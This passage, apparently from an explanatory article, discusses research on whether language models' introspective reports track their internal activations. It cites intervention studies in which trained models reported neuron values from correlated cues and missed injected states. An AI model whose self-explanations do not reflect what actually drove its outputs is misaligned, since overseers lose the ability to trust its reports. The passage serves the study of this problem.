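This makes it possible to catch reports that are right for the wrong reason. Suppose an operator estimates the temperature of a bearing housing from how long the pump has been running. He will usually be close, but if someone heats the housing with a torch, his estimate won't change. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found the same fault in models they had trained to report the activation of a single neuron, one of the network's computing units. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced the value, the reports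 often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had been using other signals that normally accompanied the neuron's value.

Including replaced values in the training fixed much of the problem, but the ability didn't extend to neurons or layers outside the training. Models can also fail to report larger states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a state representing pain. The state changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could detect it where the answer formed, but the model reported it no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

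Even for one model and one kind of change, accuracy depends on the layer where the researcher makes the change. The OLMo model located 89.6 percent of changes made at its first layer but only 37.7 percent at another layer. Rubin and colleagues made those changes four times as large as a typical activation, and nothing like that happens when a model answers an ordinary question.

An engineer who asks a model why it diagnosed a worn bearing therefore can't trust the explanation just because the model succeeded at detecting "bread". He would need to find the activations that represent the hot housing, change them, and see whether the diagnosis and the explanation both change. If only the diagnosis changes, the explanation doesn't reflect the heat's influence. If only the explanation changes, the model is citing heat that didn't affect the diagnosis.
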